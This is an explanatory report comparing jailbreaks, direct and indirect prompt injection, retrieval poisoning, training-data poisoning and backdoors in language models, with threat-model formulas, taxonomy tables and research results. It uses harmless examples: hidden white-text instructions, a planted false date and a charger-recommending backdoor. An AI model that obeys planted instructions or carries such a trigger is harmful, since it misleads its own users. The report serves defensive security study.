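# Attacks on retrieved content and training data compared with attacks on model inputs

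## Where a language model gets its text, and who can tamper with it

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, what text is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it is given when it answers. That text includes the user's question and often documents that a search tool has fetched. Someone who wants the model to give a wrong or harmful answer can therefore manipulate the question, the documents or the training text. Security researchers compare these attacks by writing out a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

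These points of attack are easy to confuse, because the same web page can end up as training text or as a fetched document.

### One web page, two routes

Suppose a local history society publishes a page about a lighthouse, and the page contains the sentence "The lamp first shone in 1871."

Training is the slow way for text to reach a model. A program called a crawler follows links and copies the pages it finds. The model's developer combines an enormous number of these copies, deletes duplicates and obvious junk, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nobody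 can read that much, so programs do nearly all of the checking.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, works through these tokens. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training program computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | the tokens before it)

The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When it reaches "The lamp first shone in", the shift makes "1871" slightly more probable after those words. A fact that appears on only one page out of billions may have almost no effect on the weights. If many pages repeat it, the finished model can often give the date without a page that states it in the input.

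The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on smaller, selected data to shape its behaviour. (The developer's own fine-tuning stages are called post-training.) In OpenAI's InstructGPT pipeline, which Vassilev and colleagues use as their example, people first write exemplary answers for the model to imitate. Other people then compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and a last round of training rewards the outputs that the second model scores highly. These steps don't use the lighthouse page, but many strangers may still contribute to them, since developers sometimes collect the examples and ratings from large numbers of people. Companies that build on a finished model often fine-tune it again on their own data.

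After that, the weights stay fixed. If the society later corrects the lamp's date to 1873 on its page, the model keeps the old date until somebody trains it, or its successor, on a newer copy.

The fast route is through inference, when a trained model produces an answer. Suppose a tourist asks an assistant when the lighthouse started operating. The software around the model queries a search engine, downloads the society's page and pastes its text into the context. The context is all the text a model reads for one answer: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message, retrieved documents and the results of any other tools. The model takes "1871" from the page without any change to its weights. Once the society corrects the page, the next tourist can get the right date if the tool downloads a fresh copy. Some companies use separate programs to collect training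 text and to fetch pages during inference. OpenAI, for instance, has used a crawler named GPTBot for the first and an agent named ChatGPT-User for the second.

### How a search step picks a document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks documents from a collection and puts them in the model's context. The collection may be the open web, but it is often a company's own manuals, support tickets or emails.

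In the common version much of the work happens in advance. Software splits every document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar lists. A database stores the vectors. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector q as well, and the database looks for the passages whose vectors d lie nearest. A usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the two:

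similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software takes the few passages with the highest values, perhaps five, and pastes them into the context alongside the question.

This formula scores passages by how closely they resemble the question, regardless of whether they are true or who wrote them. Operators can add checks, such as a second model that re-sorts the candidates or a rule that admits only certain authors. RAG is convenient because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, it lets an operator change the information a system uses without retraining the model. Anyone else who can add a document to the collection can also change that information.

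Two lines of notation cover the whole arrangement:

θ = Train(T)

y ~ p_θ( · | s, u, R(u, D))

A language model's answer depends on the weights produced by training, the system prompt, the user's message, and any documents that a search step retrieves in response to that message. A change to the training data can affect everyone who uses the resulting weights. A change to a document in the searched collection can affect only the answers to questions for which the search retrieves that document. A change to the user's message normally affects only one conversation.

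### The attacks, with harmless examples

A jailbreak is an input a user writes that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a developer trained a chatbot never to swear, a user who gets it to swear by asking for a scene with a foul-mouthed lighthouse keeper has jailbroken it.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In direct prompt injection the attacker does the typing. Imagine that the lighthouse has a museum, and that the museum's chatbot has a system prompt confining it to tickets and opening hours. A bored visitor types that the earlier instructions no longer apply and requests a limerick about cheese, and the chatbot obliges. No developer ever trained the model to refuse limericks, so this is no jailbreak; the visitor has overridden the operator. (Plenty of real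 attacks do both at once.)

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file that someone else's system later reads. The museum's page might include a line, in white letters on a white background, instructing AI assistants to end every answer with praise for the gift shop. A tourist who asks an assistant for the date of the lamp then gets the date followed by an advertisement for the shop. The injured party is also different, since in many such cases, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the harm falls on the system's own user.

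Prompt injection works because a language model receives the system prompt, the user's question and any web page as a single sequence of tokens, with no hard barrier separating the parts that carry authority from the rest. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a command on the site's database.

Retrieval poisoning means planting documents with false content or hidden instructions in a collection so that a system retrieves them and answers as the attacker wants. For example, a prankster adds a note to the shared folder that a museum's chatbot searches. The note repeats the question visitors usually ask and gives a wrong date, 1781, as the answer. Repeating the question brings the note's vector close to the question's, so the search step retrieves the note and the chatbot gives visitors the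 wrong date.

In training-data poisoning, the attacker plants or alters examples in the data a model learns from, so that its weights change as the attacker wants. Here the prankster puts the date 1781 on dozens of hobby sites before the crawler visits them. If the attack works, a model released the following year gives that date without looking anything up.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a word, phrase or situation. For example, a model might answer in ordinary prose until a message contains the words "paraffin lantern", and then answer in rhyme. A tester who never uses that phrase will see nothing wrong. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or by tampering with the model's weights and distributing the altered model for others to build on. Vassilev and colleagues call the second method model poisoning.

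### Where the names come from

The oldest of these distinctions is timing, which researchers in machine-learning security used to sort attacks many years before chatbots. Evasion changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself, as when small changes to the image of a stop sign lead a classifier to label it a speed limit sign. Poisoning corrupts training. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. Both were natural targets because such systems learn partly from material that attackers send them.

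Jailbreaks descend fairly directly from evasion. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, when he wrote about users who had made applications built on OpenAI's GPT-3 ignore their instructions. Those users typed the attacks themselves. In 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts directly with the victim's system. Chowdhury, Islam and colleagues' 2024 survey of attacks on language models, *Breaking Down the Defenses*, cites demonstrations from that work on Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot.

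### Injection or poisoning?

Attacks through retrieved documents don't fit well into the old division between evasion and poisoning. They resemble evasion because the documents reach the model at inference and don't change its weights, but they also resemble poisoning because the attacker contaminates a body of text in advance and then waits.

In the museum examples, the white-on-white sentence and the false date could sit on the same page and reach the model in the same search result. The sentence works by giving the model an order. The date contains no instruction, so a model that ignored every instruction in its retrieved documents would still repeat it. A defence against one may therefore do nothing against the other.

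Specialists' own examples can fit both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, includes a scenario headed "Data Poisoning" in which a job applicant hides white text in a résumé, instructing the screening system to recommend him. The label has some basis because the résumé enters a RAG collection, but the mechanism is plainly indirect prompt injection.

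The starting point of an experiment gives a cleaner cut than the wording of the hostile text. For a planted document to do its work, two things have to happen, and their probabilities multiply:

P(success) = P(system retrieves the text) × P(model does what the attacker wants | text is in the context)

Many tests of indirect injection put the hostile text straight into the context, or into a tool result that the model is certain to read. These tests measure only how often the attack works once the model has read the text. Suppose that rate is 80 per cent, and the search step retrieves the planted document one time in ten. The whole attack then succeeds 8 per cent of the time, so using the 80 per cent figure as the risk from planting a document would overstate it tenfold.

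From here on, this report classes a test as an input attack if the hostile text is already in the context when the test starts, even if the text is presented as a web page. If the text must first appear among the search results, the test is classed as a retrieval attack, whether the text contains instructions or only a false fact. A hostile email that the user has asked an assistant to summarise is an input attack, because it is certain to enter the context. A hostile note in a folder of ten thousand files is a retrieval attack, because a search may not return it. The drawback of this rule is that it splits indirect prompt injection between the two categories, and the same hidden sentence can fall under either, depending on how the experimenters set up their test.

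### How NIST and OWASP classify the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues instead classify attacks on generative models largely by what the attacker controls. Control of training data allows data poisoning, and control of the model's parameters allows model poisoning. Query access, the ordinary ability to send messages to the system, allows direct prompting attacks, which include jailbreaks and direct prompt injection. "Resource control", their term for the ability to modify documents or pages that the system will read at run time, allows indirect prompt injection.

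They put retrieval poisoning in this last class. Their example is PoisonedRAG, an attack by Wei Zou and colleagues that plants documents in a knowledge base to determine the answers to chosen questions. The classification follows from their criterion, since the attacker controls a resource, but it stretches the word "injection" to cover documents that may contain no instructions.

OWASP's scheme is a ranked list of ten risks that isn't based on a single criterion. The current edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), appeared in August. Retrieval first got its own category in the 2025 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and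 embedding weaknesses ninth. The ranking reflects a view of priorities and gives little information about how the attacks work.

Prompt injection is a broad category. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* paraphrases it as any input, from a malicious actor or a legitimate user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. This definition includes jailbreaks. Retrieval poisoning could be classed as either prompt injection or data poisoning, because the OWASP GenAI Security Project described data poisoning in 2025 as covering "embedding data" as well as pretraining and fine-tuning data.

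| Attack | Class in Vassilev and colleagues | Closest OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Direct prompting attack | Prompt injection |
| Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting attack | Prompt injection |
| Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Retrieval poisoning | Indirect prompt injection | Vector and embedding weaknesses, or data and model poisoning |
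| Training-data poisoning | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
| Backdoor | Backdoor poisoning, through training data or the model itself | Data and model poisoning |

Academic surveys group these attacks in other ways. Chowdhury and colleagues sort them into jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning, but their section on prompt injection includes an entry headed "Manipulating Training Data". Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, put poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks into one class, "data to model", because in each case hostile data compromises a model. This grouping suits their aim of tracing how weaknesses in data and models contribute to one another, but it doesn't show whether the model's weights have changed. An operator repairing the damage needs to know this, because deleting a bad document from a collection takes minutes, while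 removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining.

The choice of scheme also affects counts of papers. Someone using NIST's headings will count PoisonedRAG as a prompt injection, while someone using OWASP's will probably count it as a weakness of vectors and embeddings. Their counts could give different pictures of how much attention retrieval gets, even if they read the same papers and agree on what each one describes.

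## What each kind of attacker must control, know and wait for

A few symbols make the attacks easier to compare. Let y be the system's answer, f the model, c the context and θ the weights:

y = f(c; θ)

c = (s, u, e, R(u, D))

θ = Train(T)

As before, s is the system prompt, u the user's message, D the searched collection, R the search step and T the training data. We add e for text that enters the context without a search, such as an email the user has asked an assistant to summarise. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, uses nearly the same formula.

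Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection change u, a hidden instruction in the email changes e, retrieval poisoning changes D, and training-data poisoning changes T. A typed message goes straight into f, but a planted document must first get through R, which returns a handful of passages out of perhaps millions. A planted training example must get through Train, which covers crawling, filtering, pretraining and all later tuning. By the end, the example has left at most a small shift in the weights.

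The symbols also clarify some loosely used terms. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that "poisoning" alone is too vague, because the poisoned object may be pretraining data, a RAG collection, a tool's description or an assistant's stored memory. "Backdoor" is also vague. Tran and colleagues describe "test-time" backdoors, in which the search returns a planted document only when the question contains a trigger. This attack changes D but not θ, so it is retrieval poisoning with a narrow target.

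### Choosing data for a model that does not exist yet

A jailbreaker has a search problem with one level:

maximise over u: A(f(c; θ))

Here A is a score for how well the answer serves the attacker. The model's weights are fixed, so the jailbreaker can type a message, read the answer and adjust the wording.

A poisoner's problem has two levels:

maximise over P: A(θ_P), where θ_P = argmin over θ of Loss(T ∪ P; θ)

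P is the planted data, and θ_P is the set of weights that results from training on the ordinary and planted data together. The attacker chooses P at the outer level, and the developer's whole training run is the inner level. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, already described the poisoning of classifiers this way.

P affects the score only through θ_P. To improve a planted example, the attacker would like to know how much a slight change to it would move the finished weights, and *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) identifies calculating this as the hard part. Early attacks avoided the difficulty by targeting simple models whose training problem has an exact solution, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). For neural networks, researchers approximate the solution to the inner training problem with a few steps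 of training.

None of this helps an outsider much against a commercial language model, because the outsider doesn't have T, doesn't know the training recipe and can't afford a trial run. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the researchers check that the attack works on that procedure.

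A poisoner can avoid the optimisation, because pretraining trains a model to imitate its data. The poisoner can write plain examples of the wanted behaviour and hope that enough of them get in. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short prompts and completions by hand for each of three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus. All 60 favoured one company, and 40 were used as poison. This method takes no mathematics, but the attacker gets no feedback. The attacker can rehearse on a small open model, but the results may not carry over to a target with different data, size and later tuning.

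Retrieval poisoning also has an intermediate step, because a search must return the planted document before the model can read it, but a search takes a moment while a training run can take months. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes an attacker who wants the model to repeat a false version of some fact and can insert a single document, but knows nothing about the collection, the search software, the model or the system prompt. An attacker who also has the embedding model can calculate which word substitutions raise the document's rank. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, treats this as a stronger attack that requires far more access to the system.

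An attacker who plants text for retrieval often doesn't know what question users will ask. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on a known list of questions from attacks on whatever people may later ask about a topic. The second kind needs a text that ranks well for questions whose wording the attacker has never seen.

### Whom the attacks harm

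*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the attacker defies the developer's intentions, from prompt injections, in which the attacker defies the user's. NIST's taxonomy lists the jailbreaker's goal, "misuse enablement", separately from the older goals of disrupting a system, corrupting its output and stealing private information.

The jailbreaker is usually the user, who wants the forbidden output and reads it. If the output does harm, for example by helping with a fraud, the victim is somebody outside the conversation. Poisoning, like indirect injection, harms other users. Graf and colleagues consider attackers who use a future model to spread claims or recommendations to its users, and others who only want to make the model worse.

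A provider can warn or ban a jailbreaker, but when a planted document distorts an answer, the account in the provider's logs belongs to the victim.

| | Jailbreak or direct injection | Indirect injection in text sure to be read | Retrieval poisoning | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term changed | u | e | D | T |
| Usual goal | Forbidden output, or control of an operator's chatbot | Misdirect someone else's assistant | False answers or hidden instructions | False claims, slanted preferences or backdoors |
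| Knowledge needed | How to use the system | What the assistant will read | Roughly what people will ask | Roughly what developers collect and keep |
| Write access needed | The chat box | One email, page or file | The searched collection | Pages or datasets used in training |
| Delay | Seconds | Until the assistant reads the text | Until the document is searchable and someone asks | Until the next model's release |
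| People affected | Usually only the attacker's session | Users whose assistants read the text | Users whose questions bring up the document | Potentially every user of the model |
| Persistence | One conversation | While the text stays in place | Until deletion, or until better matches outrank it | Until retraining, though later tuning may weaken it |
| Removal | End the conversation | Delete the text | Delete the document and its vector | Retrain, or try to cancel its influence |
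| Tracing | Account and chat logs | Logs of what the assistant read | Logs of what the search returned | A search through the training data |

The write access in the table's third column is easier to get than it may sound. *TriShieldRAG* considers collections that several parties can write to, such as a wiki, a set of crawled pages or a folder of user submissions. Retrieval libraries such as FAISS, which is widely used to search vectors, keep no record of who owns a document or who may add one. The surrounding software has to track this, and an attacker with a legitimate account may pass its checks.

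The access an attacker needs to poison training data depends on the training stage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, consider altering public web pages a practical way to poison pretraining data. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, concluded from a survey of practitioners that research often assumes attackers have too much access.

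A bad answer is easiest to trace when its cause is still in the context. A RAG operator who logs the retrieved passages can reread them. For trained weights, NIST describes "poison forensics", which starts from an attack detected in use and works back to the training examples responsible. Approximate unlearning methods adjust the existing weights, which takes less compute than retraining but gives a weaker guarantee that the examples' influence is gone.

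### A backdoor may need a second delivery

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a backdoor attack into an injection phase, when the attacker corrupts training, and an activation phase, when an input containing the trigger reaches the finished model. Changing T may therefore not be enough, because someone also has to get the trigger into u, e or D.

The attacker can enter the trigger personally. NIST mentions backdoors in which a secret phrase works as a universal jailbreak, so whoever planted it can later type it and get any forbidden answer. The attacker can also hide the trigger in a web page and wait for a model to read it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of websites that contain a trigger phrase to make a model useless whenever it retrieves their content.

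A third option is a trigger that innocent people will supply, such as the name of a politician or a product. Fendley and colleagues call it an "identity trigger" when the attacker does not change the inputs at inference. A common trigger reaches many victims without further effort from the attacker, but a tester may also type it by chance. A rare string of characters is much harder to find, but it has no effect until someone includes it in an input.

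### Who moves last

The side that moves last can respond to what the other side has done. For input attacks this is usually the attacker, who faces a finished system and can keep trying. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with attacks that they adapted to each one. Their success rate was above 90 per cent for most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. (A provider can still patch its system afterwards, so a real contest has further rounds.)

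A training-data poisoner has to move first. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument most fully. Its "attackers" are people protecting their privacy, who use a program such as Fawkes to make tiny changes to their photos before posting them. They hope that facial recognition systems trained on the photos will fail to recognise them. Once a company has copied a photo, the person who posted it can't improve the changes in that copy. The company can then pick a training method that defeats them, or wait for one. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and a recognition model published in March 2021 made it ineffective.

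The company could even ignore every photo posted after the new method appeared and apply the method to the photos it had already saved. Because the company keeps its model private, the people in the photos never learn whether their disguise worked.

Anthropic makes a milder version of the argument for language models. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker picks the samples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. That seems right, but much of the defender's advantage in the facial recognition case came from conditions that don't apply to language models.

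The biggest difference is whether the attacker or the developer has to succeed every time. A person hiding from facial recognition must fool all future models, since one good model is enough to identify them. A propagandist may be satisfied with one bad release of a popular chatbot, so the developer must stop every attempt.

The developer of a language model also rarely has samples of the poison, whereas a company could run Fawkes, a public tool, on its own photos and use the results to train a model to resist or detect it. Falling back on old data is harder too, because a face changes little in ten years but a language model trained only on old text will be out of date. Anyone can question a public chatbot, so a poisoner can check whether the attack worked and plant something better before the next crawl. This loop is much faster in systems that learn continuously from their users. NIST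 lists real poisoning attempts against such systems, including Gmail's spam filter, in which the attackers relied on regular updates.

Inspection after the fact has limits of its own. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the defender's chances in a mathematical game:

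1. The attacker picks an ordinary function f that sorts inputs into two classes.
2. Chance picks one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function, f*, which differs from f on x* but on no more than a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

With unlimited computing power, the best probability of a right answer that the defender can guarantee is

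max(1/2, 1 − k × VC × ε)

where k stays within fixed bounds. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way, and so measures how flexible they are. The defence samples the function's answers on other inputs, predicts from them what the answer to the suspect input should be, and compares. It repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. For simple functions and rare backdoors it nearly always works. For very flexible functions, the formula guarantees nothing better than a coin toss. With limited computing power the outlook is worse, since under certain cryptographic assumptions no efficient defence exists for the broad class of functions that circuits of moderate size can compute.

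The game picks the trigger at random, which helps the defender. Real poisoners choose their triggers, and Christiano and colleagues explain that an undetectable backdoor would be too easy to insert if the game's attacker could do the same. But the game also lets its attacker rewrite the function at will, which is far more power than planting web pages gives. So it shows that a defender who moves second still needs some idea of what to look for, but it doesn't prove that defenders can't detect poison from the web.

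An attacker who plants a document for retrieval can ask the live assistant a question, see whether the document comes up, and edit it the same day. The operator can delete it just as quickly, so how long the attack lasts depends largely on how often someone checks for planted documents.

### A chain of probabilities

With training data included, the earlier two-step formula for retrieval becomes a longer chain:

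P(success) = P(placed) × P(selected) × P(survives filtering) × P(survives later training) × P(set off)

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. "Selected" means that a crawler copies the text or a search returns it. "Set off" means that the right question or trigger arrives and the model responds as the attacker wanted. For a typed jailbreak, placing and selection are certain and later training doesn't apply, which leaves any input filter and the model's response. A jailbreaker can also repeat the attempt. If one try works 5 per cent of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is

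1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 ≈ 92 per cent

Graf and colleagues estimated the early links of the chain for comments on web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. To avoid polluting real sites, they swapped their own text for existing comments in saved copies. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 per cent of these comments, and the filters of a real training pipeline then passed 5.5 per cent of the pages:

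0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often than poisoned pages, at 7.2 per cent, so the filters were mostly removing poor-quality pages whether or not they were poisoned.

In Souly and colleagues' tests, 250 documents in the training data were enough for a simple backdoor. At 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place that many. The work would be less than this suggests, because a program can check whether a page has comments before posting, and only about 6,300 of the pages would have them. But the estimate assumes that comment sections accept the posts and that the next crawl includes the pages.

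A single failed step can also stop an attack entirely. Graf and colleagues looked at online advertisements as another way to put text on other people's pages, but found that ad content never appears in the text that crawlers extract.

A field observation supports the estimate that a little of this material gets through. The program Nepenthes traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a search for pages from one such maze in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. Common Crawl had captured 36 of the maze's pages in the two crawls examined, and one of them had reached FineWeb, which is too few to estimate a rate. The language filter had rated that page's gibberish as English with a confidence of 0.985.

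Whether planted text survives depends partly on its content. Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Later fine-tuning on clean data had a larger effect. Their smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 per cent of the planted preference, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Commercial models are far larger, so it is hard to say how much they would keep.

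An attack that depends on many documents may need several hundred pages in the training data to have any effect. Multiplying the chain's probabilities for a single page by the number of pages planted gives the expected number that get through, but not the chance that the attack succeeds. The pages also don't succeed or fail independently, because one filter rule that matches the attacker's wording can remove them all.

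### A faulty charger, by four routes

Suppose a seller wants a shop's AI assistant to recommend a phone charger that overheats. The assistant gets 100,000 questions about chargers a month. The numbers in this example are invented.

By typing a prompt into a private chat, the seller can get the assistant to praise the charger nine times out of ten, but nobody else sees the answer. To reach shoppers, the seller advertises a "discount code" that is really a prompt for them to paste into their own chats. If a thousand people see the advert, 2 per cent paste the prompt and it works half the time, the attack misleads 10 people.

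**The product listing.** Each month 3,000 shoppers ask the assistant about one seller's charger, so it always reads the listing, where the seller has hidden an instruction. A filter has a 20 per cent chance of missing the instruction, and the model follows it in 30 per cent of the conversations if the filter does miss it. The expected number of people misled is therefore 180 a month. But the seller can test the listing and rewrite it. If each of ten versions has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing the filter, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one passes, and the expected number rises to about 800.

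**A fake review.** The seller adds a glowing review to the collection that the assistant searches. There is a 50 per cent chance that moderators leave it up and an 80 per cent chance that the filter passes it, since it contains no instructions. If it passes both, the search returns it for 4 per cent of charger questions, and a quarter of those answers recommend the charger. The review therefore has a 40 per cent chance of misleading 1,000 people a month, and otherwise misleads nobody. The average is 400 people a month.

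**The training data.** The seller posts praise for the charger on 20,000 web pages. Half of the posts stay up, a crawler copies 40 per cent of those, and the filters keep 5 per cent of the copies, which leaves 200 pages. If these pages have a 30 per cent chance of biasing the pretrained model towards the charger, and the bias has a 20 per cent chance of surviving later training, the attack has a 6 per cent chance of working. If it works, the assistant recommends the charger in 2 per cent of its answers about chargers, or 2,000 answers a month, so the expected number of recommendations is 120 a month.

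| Route | Calculation | People misled per month, on average | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted prompt | 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 | 10 | The shopper closes the chat |
| Product listing, one version | 3,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 180 | The shop edits the listing |
| Fake review | 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.04 × 0.25 | 400 | The shop deletes the review |
| Training data, one shop | 100,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.02 | 120 | The shop changes to a clean model |
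| Training data, 50 shops | 5,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.02 | 6,000 | Every shop changes to a clean model |

The last row assumes that 50 shops of the same size use the same model. Training-data poisoning then misleads by far the most people on average, even though it fails 94 times in 100. It is also the slowest attack, and the charger may be off the market by the time the model is released.

A backdoor would be harder to notice. The seller could try to make the model recommend the charger only when the phrase "travel-safe" appears. If one shopper in 10,000 writes that phrase, it would appear in only 10 questions a month. The seller can raise that number by putting the phrase in the product listing, but would then need to control text the model reads at inference as well as its training data.

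The ranking depends heavily on the invented numbers, especially the probability that the tilt survives later training. If that probability is 1 per cent instead of 20, the number of people misled across 50 shops falls from 6,000 to 300, which is fewer than the fake review misleads in one shop.

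## Experiments on prompts: jailbreaks and injected instructions

The charger example relied on a guess about how often a model follows instructions in hostile text it has read. Researchers can measure that rate directly for jailbreaks and injected instructions. They need a working model and something to put in its context, but no training run or search engine.

### How the tests work

To test jailbreaks, researchers choose a model, keep it fixed, and collect requests that it ought to refuse. JailbreakBench, a common collection, has 100 of them, on subjects such as fraud, malware and harassment. An attack method rewrites each request, the model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer delivers what the request asked for. The judge is sometimes a person but usually another language model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review and benchmark of jailbreaks, define success like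 this:

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true

P is the original request, T is the rewriting and M is the model. The judge compares the answer with P because the rewritten prompt may disguise the request too well for the judge to recognise it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts for which the judge returns "true".

The rate also depends on the query budget, which is the number of times the attacker may try each request.

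Some attack methods use the model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt make a refusal less likely, so they work directly only on models whose weights the attacker has. Others need only the model's answers. A program can mutate prompts and keep the ones that do best, a second language model can write and revise them, or the attacker can spread a request over several turns of conversation. On one small open model, Xu and colleagues found that the average number of tokens used ranged from about 900 to 444,000, depending on the method. People also write attacks by hand, often better than software does. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants together broke all of a selected set of defended scenarios, while automated search broke 69 per cent of them.

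An injection test uses a planted request instead of a forbidden one. For the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools. In one, the assistant calls a tool to book a tutoring session for a user, and the tool's reply contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the assistant next calls an unrelated tool to log blood pressure and heart rate numbers supplied by the attacker. A program can check this by comparing the call with the one the attacker intended, so the test doesn't require judging whether a response is harmful.

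### Two explanations from 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

Wei and colleagues called one cause of jailbreaks "competing objectives". A chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly, and the model may then answer the harmful request. To check that the conflict was responsible, Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions in one such attack. The reversed version produced no forbidden content for any request in their set.

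The other is "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned an obscure encoding from the web, while nearly all its refusal training used ordinary sentences. It can then understand and answer a request in that encoding that it would have refused in plain text.

Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 32 requests from the companies' own red-teaming (attacks that a developer commissions to find weaknesses) and 317 more that both models refused when given without an attack. The attacks worked on all 32, and on more than 96 per cent of the requests overall. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not fix the problem, because the training goals themselves conflict and a more capable model can process more kinds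 of text that safety training has missed.

Later results fit the second explanation quite well. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, an attack using ciphers worked on 9.5 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and on 42.5 per cent of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far more capable model that resisted most other attacks better. The older model probably resisted this attack better because it read ciphers badly. A low success rate can mean that the model failed to carry out the disguised request, so it is weak evidence that the model is safe. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in their own tests, reported in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a title shared by many computer security reviews).

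Developers have made more progress against one attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue text plausibly. The attack pushes the model to begin its reply with words of agreement, which makes a refusal unlikely. It worked 95 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but between 0 and 5 per cent of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o1-mini. It still worked 99 per cent of the time on DeepSeek-v3.

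### Why injection is a different problem

A model can resist many jailbreaks by recognising a harmful subject. This helps less against prompt injection, because the planted request may be as innocent as booking a taxi. The only problem is its source, which is hard to tell in a single stream of text. Software can put markers around a retrieved page, but the model has to learn to respect them, and an attacker can imitate the way operators write. The model also can't simply ignore every instruction in a document, because a user may ask it to follow the steps in a manual.

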